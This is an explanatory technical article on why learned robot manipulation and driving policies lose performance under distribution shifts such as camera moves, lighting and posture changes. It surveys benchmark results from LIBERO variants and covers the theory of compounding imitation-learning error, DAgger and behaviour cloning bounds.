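# Why learned control policies fail outside their training conditions, and whether changing their internal representations helps

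## What is a learned control policy, and when is it outside its training distribution?

A control policy is a rule for choosing a machine's next action from what the machine observes. In a learned control policy, the rule is a neural network whose parameters are learned from recordings of people doing the task or from the machine's own trial and error. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write a policy as π(u | x), a mapping from a state x to an action u. The mapping may return one action or a probability for each possible action.

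Such a policy can succeed almost every time in its training conditions and then fail after a change that a person would hardly notice. According to *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), even a slight bump to the camera significantly reduces performance. *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (Nakura, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) still describes current policies as brittle to changes of viewpoint.

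For example, a robot arm is trained to pick up a cup from a table. A camera on a stand about a metre away films the scene, sensors in the joints report the arm's posture, and the instruction reads "pick up the cup". The camera stays in the same place throughout training, and the arm nearly always succeeds. Then someone moves the camera ten centimetres to the side. The cup, the table and the arm are where they were, so the same motion would still pick up the cup.

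### Encoder and action head

It helps to cut the network in two. An encoder φ turns the raw observation into features, which are vectors of numbers inside the network, and an action head g turns the features into an action:

action = g(φ(observation))

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers. The command to the arm may need only seven, six for the motion of the hand and one for the gripper. To get from one to the other, the network has to keep the position of the cup but can discard the grain of the table. The equation doesn't guarantee that it will do so, because what φ keeps depends on the training.

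*SACQ* (2026), a paper on compressing robot policies, lists four parts for the large models that now dominate the field: a vision encoder, a projector that converts visual features into a form a language model can process, the language model, and an action head. The first three together make up φ in the notation above, although many papers use "encoder" only for the first. Action heads vary widely. The head in GR00T N1.7 starts from noise and refines it over a fixed number of steps into a sequence of actions, while the head in OpenVLA-OFT is a small network that outputs the whole sequence in one pass.

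The boundary between the representation φ and the head is clearest when engineers attach a separate head to a pretrained representation. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) says this design makes the link between representation and action explicit. In other designs, the head uses every layer of the language model, so where φ ends is partly a matter of convention.

### Demonstrations, rewards and pretrained models

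Behaviour cloning treats control as supervised learning. A person operates the arm while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. Training then minimises the average of ℓ(g(φ(o)), a) over the recorded pairs of observation o and action a, where ℓ measures the gap between the network's action and the person's. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that the method assumes the expert acts optimally and the demonstrations are enough to infer the correct action for any state. *LeRobot* (2026), which traces the method to Pomerleau's 1988 work, points out that nobody has to design a reward and that the robot faces fewer of the risks of exploration. But because the loss is an average over the recorded pairs, it doesn't directly constrain what the network does with observations that aren't in the recording.

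Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy with a score instead of recorded demonstrations. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, which might be 1 when the cup leaves the table and 0 otherwise. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, E[Σ γ^t r_t], where the discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. The policy produces its own training data, and Gammelli and colleagues stress that each action influences both the states that follow and the data collected from them. An RL policy therefore gets practice with its own mistakes, which clean demonstrations do not offer. It still has a training distribution, so a policy trained in a simulator with one camera position has no experience of other positions.

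A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that both models take images and text as input, so a policy that starts from a vision-language model and then trains on robot demonstrations can inherit knowledge from billions of image-text pairs on the web. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) writes the observation at time t as o_t = [I_t, ℓ_t, q_t], where I_t is the camera images, ℓ_t is the instruction, and q_t is the robot's reading of its own joints. The output is usually an action chunk, a run of H future actions that the policy predicts together.

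OpenVLA is an open model that appears in many robustness tests. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as feeding the output of two vision encoders, with a combined 600 million parameters, into a language model with seven billion. It divides each dimension of the robot's motion into 256 bins and outputs the bins as if they were words. It was pretrained on more than 970,000 recorded robot trajectories. A newer family, the world-action models, also learns to predict how the scene will change.

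### Distribution shift

The training distribution p_train(o) describes which observations occur in training and how often. During use, the policy receives observations from another distribution, p_test(o). Any difference between the two is a distribution shift, and an observation that is rare or absent under p_train is out-of-distribution (OOD). Being OOD is a matter of degree, because camera images almost never repeat pixel for pixel.

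Statisticians usually add a condition and speak of covariate shift. With a as the correct action, the formula in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) becomes:

p_train(o, a) = p_train(o) · p(a | o)

p_test(o, a) = p_test(o) · p(a | o)

The second factor is the same in both lines, which means the right answer to each input stays the same when the inputs change. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and must then label cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the classifier never trained on cartoons, so a good score on photographs doesn't guarantee a good score on cartoons.

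This condition is slightly too strict for a robot, because moving the camera changes the correct action for a given part of the image even when the correct action for the situation stays the same. If the policy has learned a fixed relation between places in the image and places on the table, it treats a cup in the centre of the image as being at one particular spot. After the camera moves, the centre of the image shows a spot ten centimetres away. Most cups are narrower than that, so the gripper misses.

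*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits one step of interaction into five components: the starting situation, how a situation produces an observation, how the policy's output becomes an executed action, how the world responds, and the reward. A shift is a change in at least one of these. For example, moving the camera changes only the second, p(o | s), which is the distribution of observations o given the situation s.

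In their own, more extreme illustration, a robot starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. "Left" appears in the picture 70% of the time in both periods, so the distribution of observations is identical even though the starting probabilities and the camera have both changed. Someone who monitored only the first images would miss the change. The useful definition for control therefore holds fixed the correct action for each situation, where "situation" includes everything that matters to the task, even things no camera shows.

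A policy can pick up the cup from the new viewpoint only if it has information about the camera's position relative to the robot. It might infer this from the visible base of the arm or the edge of the table, or an engineer could supply it as an extra input. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) considers both options and warns that a single model needs more training data if it must estimate the camera's position while also learning to manipulate objects.

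### Five kinds of change

Benchmarks divide shifts in different ways. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, classify shifts by which of three things they change: the initial images, the instruction, or how an expert would have to act. A new viewpoint changes only the images. A heavier cup that looks the same changes only the expert's actions, and a cup in a new place changes both the images and the actions.

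The table groups the changes by where they enter, with an example of each using the arm and its cup. The last column addresses the question about the expert.

| What changes | Before the arm starts | While the arm is moving | Does the required motion change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The tablecloth is green; in training it was white | The room light goes off | No |
| Camera viewpoint | The camera stands ten centimetres to the side | Someone knocks the camera | No |
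| The robot's own state | The arm starts from an unfamiliar posture | A push displaces a joint | Yes, a new path to the same cup |
| Dynamics | The cup is full, or its surface is slippery | The cup begins to slip | Often: a firmer grip, a slower lift |
| Task or instruction | "Lift the mug", or a cup in a new place | Someone rewords the request or moves the cup | Not for a rewording; yes for a moved cup |

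A "yes" in that column means that the policy has to produce a motion it may never have been trained on, which is harder than ignoring a tablecloth. It does not mean that the rule has changed, since an expert uses the same rule to reach for a cup on the left or on the right.

The rows also differ in whether the policy can observe what changed. A green tablecloth, an odd posture and a reworded request all appear in the observation, so a good enough policy could respond correctly to each. But until the arm begins to lift an opaque cup, the images and joint readings are the same whether the cup is full or empty, so no encoder can detect the difference in weight.

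Evidence on the five rows is uneven, and much of it comes from variants of LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Fei and colleagues vary object layout, camera, starting posture, wording, lighting, background and image noise. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) lists 42 changes but explicitly excludes mass, friction, stiffness and damping. Neither benchmark therefore tests how a policy handles a heavy or slippery cup.

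### Before the task or during it

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* distinguishes static shifts from runtime shifts, which correspond to the two middle columns of the table. Its 22 static shifts are in place before the policy acts and stay fixed for the whole episode. Its 20 runtime shifts begin while the policy is acting. The camera appears in both groups, as a fixed offset in the first and as a movement during the task in the second.

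*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why the timing of a camera change matters even when the camera ends up in the same place. After a mid-task change, the policy must continue from a state it reached using earlier observations. It may also still be executing a chunk of actions that it predicted before the change. Five of the policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* predict between 8 and 32 actions at a time, so a policy may not respond to a knocked camera until much of a reach is over.

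A late change can also be easier to handle than a shift present from the start, because the robot may have finished most of the task. If the gripper is already around the cup when the camera moves, little of the remaining work depends on the image. A policy that keeps earlier frames could also, in principle, detect that the whole image jumped while the joints stayed still, whereas a static shift produces no such jump. So a policy's result on one kind of shift is a poor guide to its result on the other.

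### Brittleness

A policy is brittle if its success rate falls substantially under a change that leaves the task equally feasible. Fei and colleagues use the word for drops from 95% to below 30% under what they call modest changes, but they don't set a threshold.

The changed task must be "equally feasible", meaning no harder than the original. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* kept every object within reach, made sure that a collision-free route existed, and reviewed recordings of each altered task in six rounds. These steps ensure that the tasks are feasible, but not that they are equally feasible. An obstacle in the path or a screen in front of the target makes the task harder for any policy, so some loss of success there is not a sign of brittleness. The ten-centimetre camera move leaves the task equally feasible as long as the cup stays in view. Where resources allow, a good check is to train a second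 policy in the changed condition. If it succeeds as often as the first policy did in the original condition, the task has not become harder.

The other is the size of the change. Moving a camera ten centimetres sideways at a distance of one metre turns its line of sight by about six degrees. The camera changes in *LIBERO-Plus* include rotations of 2 to 10 degrees on the spot, moves around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, and distances up to twice the original. Many of these are far larger than a bump, and some are too large to call "modest". An average over all of them does not show how much a small move would hurt performance.

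Brittleness is also different from ordinary error. A policy that drops the cup three times in a hundred under its training conditions will keep doing so elsewhere, and those failures are part of its baseline error rate. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by running each case twice from the same starting state, once with the change and once without, with identical actions up to the moment of the change. They count the cases where the policy succeeds without the change but fails with it, and report them as a share of all the cases it solves without the change. A weak policy solves few cases to begin with, so the raw difference in successes can make it look robust.

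Adversarial inputs are another separate problem. An adversarial input is one that somebody has searched for, often with access to the network's internals, to make the network fail. The classic example is a pattern of pixel changes too faint for a person to see. Such a search finds the worst case within some limit, whereas the camera moved by accident when someone cleaned the table and put the stand back slightly to one side.

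## How much performance do policies lose when conditions change?

Early measurements came from video games. CoinRun (2018) and Procgen, a set of 16 games introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), generate their levels automatically, so an agent can be tested on levels it hasn't seen in training. Agents usually train on 200 or 500 levels. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that after this training, leading algorithms of the time did significantly worse on the full range of levels than on the training levels in every game.

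Most current evidence on robots comes from LIBERO, a benchmark of 40 simulated tasks in four suites of ten. The suites vary the spatial arrangement, the objects, the goal and the length of the task. The original test conditions closely resemble the demonstrations, and many policies succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes such scores largely to rote memorization. Later benchmarks based on LIBERO change the conditions in a controlled way and measure how often policies still succeed.

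### Seven kinds of change

Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 altered tasks, 500 for each of their seven kinds of change in each suite, and tested ten openly available models on them. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the ten. π0 is a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and π0-FAST is a variant that compresses its actions into tokens.

| Model | Original | Camera | Starting posture | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
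|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

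Averaged over all ten models, performance fell by 62 percentage points when the camera was moved and by 60 when the starting posture was changed. It fell by 40 points with image noise, about 30 each with changes in lighting and object layout, 25 with reworded instructions and 23 with a new background. The posture changes shifted the joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians, which would be up to about 29 degrees. The loss from the moved camera is more surprising, since a changed posture requires a new motion and a moved camera does not.

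Part of the spread in the camera column comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist. The benchmark moves only the camera that films the whole scene, and OpenVLA-OFT scores 59.7% with the wrist image but 16.8% without it. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore masks the wrist image in both training and testing, describing it as an undisturbed shortcut. A second view doesn't guarantee robustness, since π0 also takes several images and scores only 15.8% with a moved camera. Fei and colleagues credit varied training data for the robustness of both π0 and π0-FAST, but π0-FAST scores 66.4% on the same test, so something else must matter a good deal.

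These numbers are for models from 2024 and 2025. By November 2026, *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) had reported 94.5% on the camera changes and 91.7% on the wording changes for its model NEO-VLA, though it warned that training data and test protocols differ between papers. Other recent models score well below that. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), the average over the seven kinds of change ranged from 60.0% to 76.2%, depending on which visual features the policy learned to predict.

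### Which cues the models use

A success rate does not show what a policy relies on, so Fei and colleagues added four diagnostic tests.

Fei and colleagues split the layout changes into added objects and moved targets. For five of the models, including π0 and UniVLA, extra objects on the table made little difference to performance, while moving the target caused a large drop. They conclude that the models had learned where the target usually is. That fits with *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, where policies kept reaching for the old location after the target had moved. The drop alone would be weaker evidence, since a policy might locate the moved target correctly and still be unable to make the new motion needed to reach it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also warns that reaching for the old location doesn't establish memorization as the cause.

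Blacking out every camera brought success to nearly zero, so the models depend on images. When only the scene camera was blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs. The close view from the wrist camera was apparently enough to complete the task in many runs, which helps explain why lighting changes had a limited effect on models with a wrist camera. OpenVLA, which has no wrist camera, lost 72 points when the lighting changed. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026) later found the same dependence on the wrist camera in other policies. Masking that camera lowered success by 56.2 points, and shifting the target by 10 centimetres in the wrist view lowered it by 33.3 points.

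In the wording column, rewording the instructions did little harm because the words had little influence on which object the models chose. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the object suite, and its performance declined significantly only on the long tasks. They then changed which object the instruction named. In a scene where the model had learned to pick up the alphabet soup, the new instruction named the tomato sauce, which was also on the table. Success dropped almost to zero because the models usually carried out the original task, which they could identify from the scene alone.

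Text can disrupt a policy's actions even where it doesn't direct them, so Fei and colleagues' claim that the models ignore language altogether is too strong as a general claim. OpenVLA lost 50 points from rewording alone, which could not happen if the text had no effect on its actions. When Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added competing content to the instruction in *LIBERO-MOR*, OpenVLA-OFT fell to 0.4% of its undisturbed success rate, though five of the seven models they tested kept around 60% or more of theirs.

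### Static and runtime shifts

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies on eight tasks, two from each suite, under its 22 static and 20 runtime shifts. Success rates without any shift ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. Static shifts lowered them by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points. Runtime shifts lowered them by 16.7 to 32.5 points, averaging 26.5. The table shows nine of the policies.

| Policy | No shift | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
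|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT+ | 92.1 | 59.2 | 63.8 |
| Anchor-Align | 91.3 | 55.9 | 61.6 |
| RIPT-VLA | 87.9 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| π0 | 63.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 |

The policies' ranking changes when conditions change. FastWAM, a world-action model, ranks second without shifts and about tenth under static shifts. π0.5, the successor to π0, scores 4.5 points below FastWAM without shifts but above it under both kinds of shift. Under static shifts, π0 loses 25.1 points, the fewest of all 17 policies, but that is 39% of its original successes, compared with 27% for MolmoAct2.

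The same disturbance can have very different effects depending on when it begins. LingBot-VA succeeded in 6.3% of runs when the camera was out of place from the start and in 60.8% when it moved during the task. When the receiving object, such as a plate or basket, changed position instead, the policy succeeded in 56.7% of runs if the change was present from the start and in 29.2% if it happened during the task. Moving the basket late can invalidate a motion already under way, whereas moving the camera late does not.

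Chen and colleagues found losses of similar size. They tested seven models under 22 disturbances at three strengths, and matched each disturbed run with an undisturbed one that used the same task and random seed. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a benchmark of long household tasks, explains that without matched starting conditions, an unusually hard episode can look like an effect of the shift. The models' success rates fell from 79–97% without disturbances to 40–63% with them. CogACT and AVA-VLA succeeded in 94% and 95% of undisturbed runs, but CogACT led by nearly nine points when disturbances were added.

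OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its undisturbed success rate under mild motion blur, 28.6% under medium blur and 2.2% under strong blur. Another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at all three strengths. It is odd that TBD-VLA's loss didn't increase with the blur, and something other than the blur may have caused it.

### Policies built for robustness

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* groups two policies separately as robustness-oriented methods, but their losses don't stand out from those of the other policies. Anchor-Align, a fine-tuning method that anchors the model's representation, lost 35.4 points under static shifts and 29.7 under runtime shifts. RIPT-VLA lost 33.1 and 27.8 points, respectively. The label fits RIPT-VLA poorly because, as Fei and colleagues describe it, the method adds reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT to raise the success rate and doesn't explicitly train against shifts.

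Fei and colleagues made OpenVLA-OFT+ by training OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful trajectories with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, wording, image noise and added objects. On *LIBERO-Plus*, overall success rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the camera angles in training were 5 degrees from those in the test, so the policy had trained on very similar views. The extra data did not vary the starting posture, and success under posture changes rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

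Almost none of this gain carried over to *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. There, OpenVLA-OFT+ averages 59.2% under static shifts, compared with 59.3% for a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites without the extra data. Under the fixed camera shift, the per-suite results average about 10% with the extra data and 14% without it.

The wrist camera also helps in *LIBERO-Plus* but hurts in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. Under the fixed camera shift in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in about 15% of runs with the wrist image and 65% without it. The likely reason is that this shift disturbs the wrist image too, while *LIBERO-Plus* leaves it intact. A claim that a policy is robust to camera changes is hard to interpret without knowing which camera moved and how.

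### Freezing the image

A policy that keeps receiving images could in principle correct its course after a disturbance. To find out how much five policies benefit from this, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* froze the image just before the disturbance, so that the policy received the last undisturbed frame over and over. The freeze lasted for one eighth of the inference steps that the policy needs for a normal run. The researchers also froze the image in runs without a disturbance and defined the feedback gain as:

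G = (S₁,live − S₁,frozen) − (S₀,live − S₀,frozen)

S₁ is the success rate with the disturbance and S₀ the rate without it. Each bracket is the benefit of fresh images over frozen ones, so a negative G means that fresh images help less after a disturbance than they normally do. It does not mean that they do harm. When the target moved during the task, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of runs with fresh images and in none with frozen ones, a benefit of 5.4 percentage points. Its G was −46.1, which implies a benefit of 51.5 points in a normal run.

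Averaged over the 20 runtime shifts, G was negative for all five policies, from −4.1 for π0.5 to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT. For changes to the robot's own state, G was positive for two policies, at +7.5 for π0.5 and +1.1 for Cosmos Policy, a world-action model.

G is a poor guide to why a policy fails if the policy nearly always fails after a disturbance. The benefit of fresh images after the disturbance can never exceed the success rate with live images, so such a policy will tend to get a negative G whether it doesn't detect the change or detects it but can't produce the motion needed to respond.

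On five of the harder disturbances, policies still failed most of the time even when they took new images more often. Average success was 21.6% when they carried out the whole predicted chunk of actions before taking a new image, 24.1% when they carried out half of it, and 19.2% when they carried out an eighth.

Pausing the robot for a while after the disturbance had a much larger effect. It raised the success rates of four of the five policies by 18.9 to 28.1 points, to within four points of their undisturbed rates or slightly above. The fifth, OpenVLA-OFT, lost 15.7 points. A pause may outlast temporary disturbances, such as a delay in the image stream, but that can't be the whole explanation if the average includes objects that moved permanently. Replaying the actions from an undisturbed run lowered every policy's average by 16.8 to 40.8 points. Returning the arm to its earlier pose changed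 little, except for OpenVLA-OFT, which lost 31.6 points.

### Several changes at once

Conditions often change together. Moving a robot to another room, for example, changes the lighting, background and camera position. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per condition. If two changes did not interact, the share of normal successes preserved under both would equal the two separate shares multiplied together, so changes that preserve 80% and 50% alone would preserve 40% as a pair. The tested pairs consistently preserved less than this calculation predicts.

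Some combinations of shifts in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* are far worse than that. In one static pair, five policies scored between 69.6% and 99.2% on the separate shifts and between 9.2% and 12.9% on the two together. The combined scores are suspiciously uniform. They are close to 12.5%, which we would expect if the combination had left only one task in eight feasible. The six rounds of human review probably did not include the combinations, because they covered 1,648 task instances, roughly the number of tasks times the number of single shifts.

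The policy π0.5 succeeded in about 66% of runs when a disturbance partway through forced it to recover and replan, and in 94% when someone reworded the instruction midway. When both happened in the same run, it succeeded in 17.5%.

### Learning from disturbed demonstrations

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested whether a policy can learn robustness on some tasks and use it on others. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on eight tasks, with ten trajectories per task, and tested it on different tasks under five families of shift. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%.

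Most of the improvement came from runs with an obstacle in the path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. This family of shifts accounts for about 15 of the 22 points gained overall. Success rose by 12.9 points for changes in the robot's state, 12.7 for the camera, 6.9 for a moved object and 2.1 for a moved receiver. Even after the extra training, the policy succeeded in only 20.8% of runs with a camera shift, while Cosmos Policy reached 57.1% with no such training. The test used new tasks but the same families of shift as in training, so it doesn't measure performance under unfamiliar kinds of shift.

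### Harder versions of the same task

All the shifts so far are meant to leave the task about as hard as before. Macaluso, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inductive Generalization for Robotic Manipulation* that such shifts mostly test interpolation within a known range. They propose a series of task variants that get harder and move further outside the training distribution. For example, a policy that has learned to stack two and three cups would have to stack four, then five. The idea comes from tests of language models on longer sequences and higher counts.

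Existing policies failed these tests, including leading VLAs that had appeared robust to distractors and similar changes. Their failure is evidence that they learned a set of motions without the rule that generates them. It differs from the brittleness discussed above because the task itself is harder. Macaluso and colleagues also describe the problem as separate from those that more data and larger models address. Tests of existing models can't establish this, because they don't measure how the same policies would perform after training on longer series.

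### A controlled study of driving

Driving policies have a similar weakness. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) used VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into scenes a policy can steer through. They described each scene by five factors (rural or urban, season, weather, day or night, and cars or animals nearby) and changed up to three at a time.

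Moving from rural to urban roads and from day to night each lowered performance by about 31 points on average. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10 points, and rain by 7. Performance dropped about 10 points from summer to fall but 85 from fall to spring. This difference probably reflects the training data as much as the seasons, since the fall-trained policy in the study had learned from a single recorded drive.

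For a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, the first change in conditions caused most of the drop in performance. When trained on rural summer days, the policy had a success rate of 100% in familiar conditions, 63% after one change, 56% after two and 49% after three. The effects of individual changes did not simply add up. Urban roads at night lowered the success rate by 28.6 points, slightly less than either change alone, while going from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered it by 81 points.

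Performance also depended on the type of network. Across all unfamiliar conditions, the transformer averaged 57.2%, a convolutional network 40.4%, and a simple fully connected network 36.9%. Policies that used frozen features from large pretrained vision models averaged 84.0% to 88.5%, but the best of them took more than two seconds per decision, compared with 17 milliseconds for the plain transformer. Giving the transformer 16 consecutive frames lowered its average to 49.2%.

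Mallak and Maalouf also report that going from 5 to 14 recorded drives added 11.8 points, but one of the policies compared was trained on spring drives and the other on summer drives. Between the two policies trained on summer drives, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. Variety had a clearer effect in one case. For a policy with pretrained features, adding night drives on rural roads raised success on urban roads by day from 60.6% to 70.1% and lowered success in the original conditions by 1.7 points.

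### Limits of the benchmarks

All the losses reported so far come from simulation, but a small test on a real robot is consistent with them. In *One View, One Action* (2026), the baseline policy succeeded in 26.7% of runs with a moved scene camera and 30.0% with a changed starting pose. The test had three tasks and five runs for each task and configuration, so the margins of error are wide. The driving simulator uses real images, but each run covers less than seven seconds of driving (200 steps at 30 frames per second).

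The range of tasks is also narrow. The three LIBERO benchmarks share the same 40 tabletop tasks, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* evaluates on only eight of them. Even without any shift, results for the same model can differ greatly between benchmarks. Fei and colleagues report a 94.2% success rate for π0 on the original tasks, while *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports 63.8%. Comparing π0's success under shifts across the two would therefore confuse the effect of the shifts with differences in set-up.

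An average loss also depends on which shifts the researchers chose. Gao and colleagues write that each project measures its own kinds of generalization, in settings that are often hard to reproduce. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, 15 of the 17 policies score 5% or less on the one static shift in how the robot executes actions, so a few more shifts of that type would have lowered nearly every average. Fei and colleagues deliberately made their benchmark harder by removing tasks that all or most of their baseline models could solve, which cut it from 14,000 tasks to 10,030. Neither benchmark weights its shifts by how often they occur where robots work, so neither average estimates how often a robot would fail there.

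The same test can be unfamiliar to one policy and familiar to another. Many VLAs train on large mixed collections of robot data before any training or testing on LIBERO, and those collections may already include views or objects similar to those in the test. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (Gao, Sadigh and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing each test task with the policy's training data to determine what kind of generalization the task requires. Without such a comparison, a high score under a shift may mean either that the policy generalizes well or that its training data already covered the shift.

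## Why do small errors carry a policy into unfamiliar states?

In the benchmarks, a policy meets unfamiliar states because somebody moves the camera or the cup. A policy can also leave its training distribution when nothing around it changes, because its own actions determine what it observes next. Suppose the arm's first movement towards the cup ends two millimetres too far to the left. The demonstrator never held the gripper exactly there, so the next observation is slightly unfamiliar and the next action is likely to be slightly worse. Errors can build up this way from one action to the next, which researchers call compounding error.

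### The quadratic bound

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the classical analysis. A task lasts T steps, and each step has a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one. The cloned policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε per step, averaged over the states the expert visits. Behaviour cloning trains only on those states.

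As long as the policy has made no error, it is in a state the expert would also have reached. The chance that its first error comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the error rate on the expert's states at that step. After the first error no guarantee holds, and in the worst case each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onwards costs 1. Adding up over all possible times of the first error gives:

extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ ε_t = T²ε

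If errors had no effect on later states, the expected number of errors would be Tε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is 1 error, while T²ε is 100, the total number of steps, so a direct calculation is more informative. If the policy has a 1% chance of a first error at each step and gets every step wrong from then on, it makes about 37 errors. With ε = 0.001, it makes about 4.9 errors in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the errors.

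Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost does grow with T². In many tasks, small errors do less harm. For example, an arm that is two millimetres off course can usually still reach the cup.

### DAgger and the ability to recover

For the cost to grow only linearly with the number of steps, T, the policy needs a low error rate on the states it reaches itself, and its mistakes have to be repairable. Ross and colleagues measure the second requirement with u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy with error rate ε on its own states then has an extra cost of at most uTε. To prove this, they start with the expert in control for the whole task and hand control to the policy one step at a time. Each handover adds at most u times the probability that the policy and the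 expert disagree at that step.

If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant. If the policy knocks the cup off the table, the expert can't repair the damage, and u can be as large as T, which makes the bound T²ε again.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a procedure for getting a low error rate on the policy's own states:

1. Record the expert's demonstrations and train a first policy on them.
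2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches. The expert may control some of the steps in early rounds, when the policy still makes many mistakes.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the states from all N rounds. With u = 3, ε_N = 0.01 and T = 100, the main term is 3. But ε_N can be larger than the original ε, because one network must fit the expert's behaviour in unfamiliar states as well as ordinary ones. DAgger also needs an expert in every round, which can be expensive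 or impossible.

### When plain cloning avoids the penalty

For years, the T² bound was a standard argument against plain behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this quadratic penalty isn't inevitable and depends largely on how one measures error.

The effect of an error rate of 0.01 per step over 100 steps depends on how the errors are distributed across runs. If the errors are independent, about 63% of runs contain at least one. If one run in a hundred is wrong at every step and the rest have no errors, the average rate is the same, but the policy matches the expert in 99% of runs. The expected number of wrong steps per run is then 1, compared with 37 in the earlier calculation.

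Foster and colleagues therefore bound the share of runs that contain any disagreement at all. Up to the first disagreement, a run under the expert and a run under the policy are identical, so this share is the same whichever of them is in control. A guarantee about the expert's runs thus carries over to the policy's own runs. To obtain one, they train with the log loss, which penalises the policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. With n demonstrations and a deterministic expert, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

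extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest total reward possible in a run, and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. The length of the task matters only if it changes one of these two quantities. If the only reward is 1 for success, R is 1 and the length has no effect. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals the number of steps, T, and the growth is linear in T.

This result requires one of the candidate policies to match the expert exactly. The policy must also use the same parameters at every time step, as nearly all neural policies do; otherwise log|Π| grows with T and the quadratic growth can return. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with T² when every step carries a reward. Where the conditions hold, Foster and colleagues prove that no method, including DAgger, can improve on linear growth for all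 sets of candidate policies. They also cloned experts for Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and the Atari game BeamRider, and found that the gap between the clones and the experts didn't widen on longer tasks when rewards were normalised for length.

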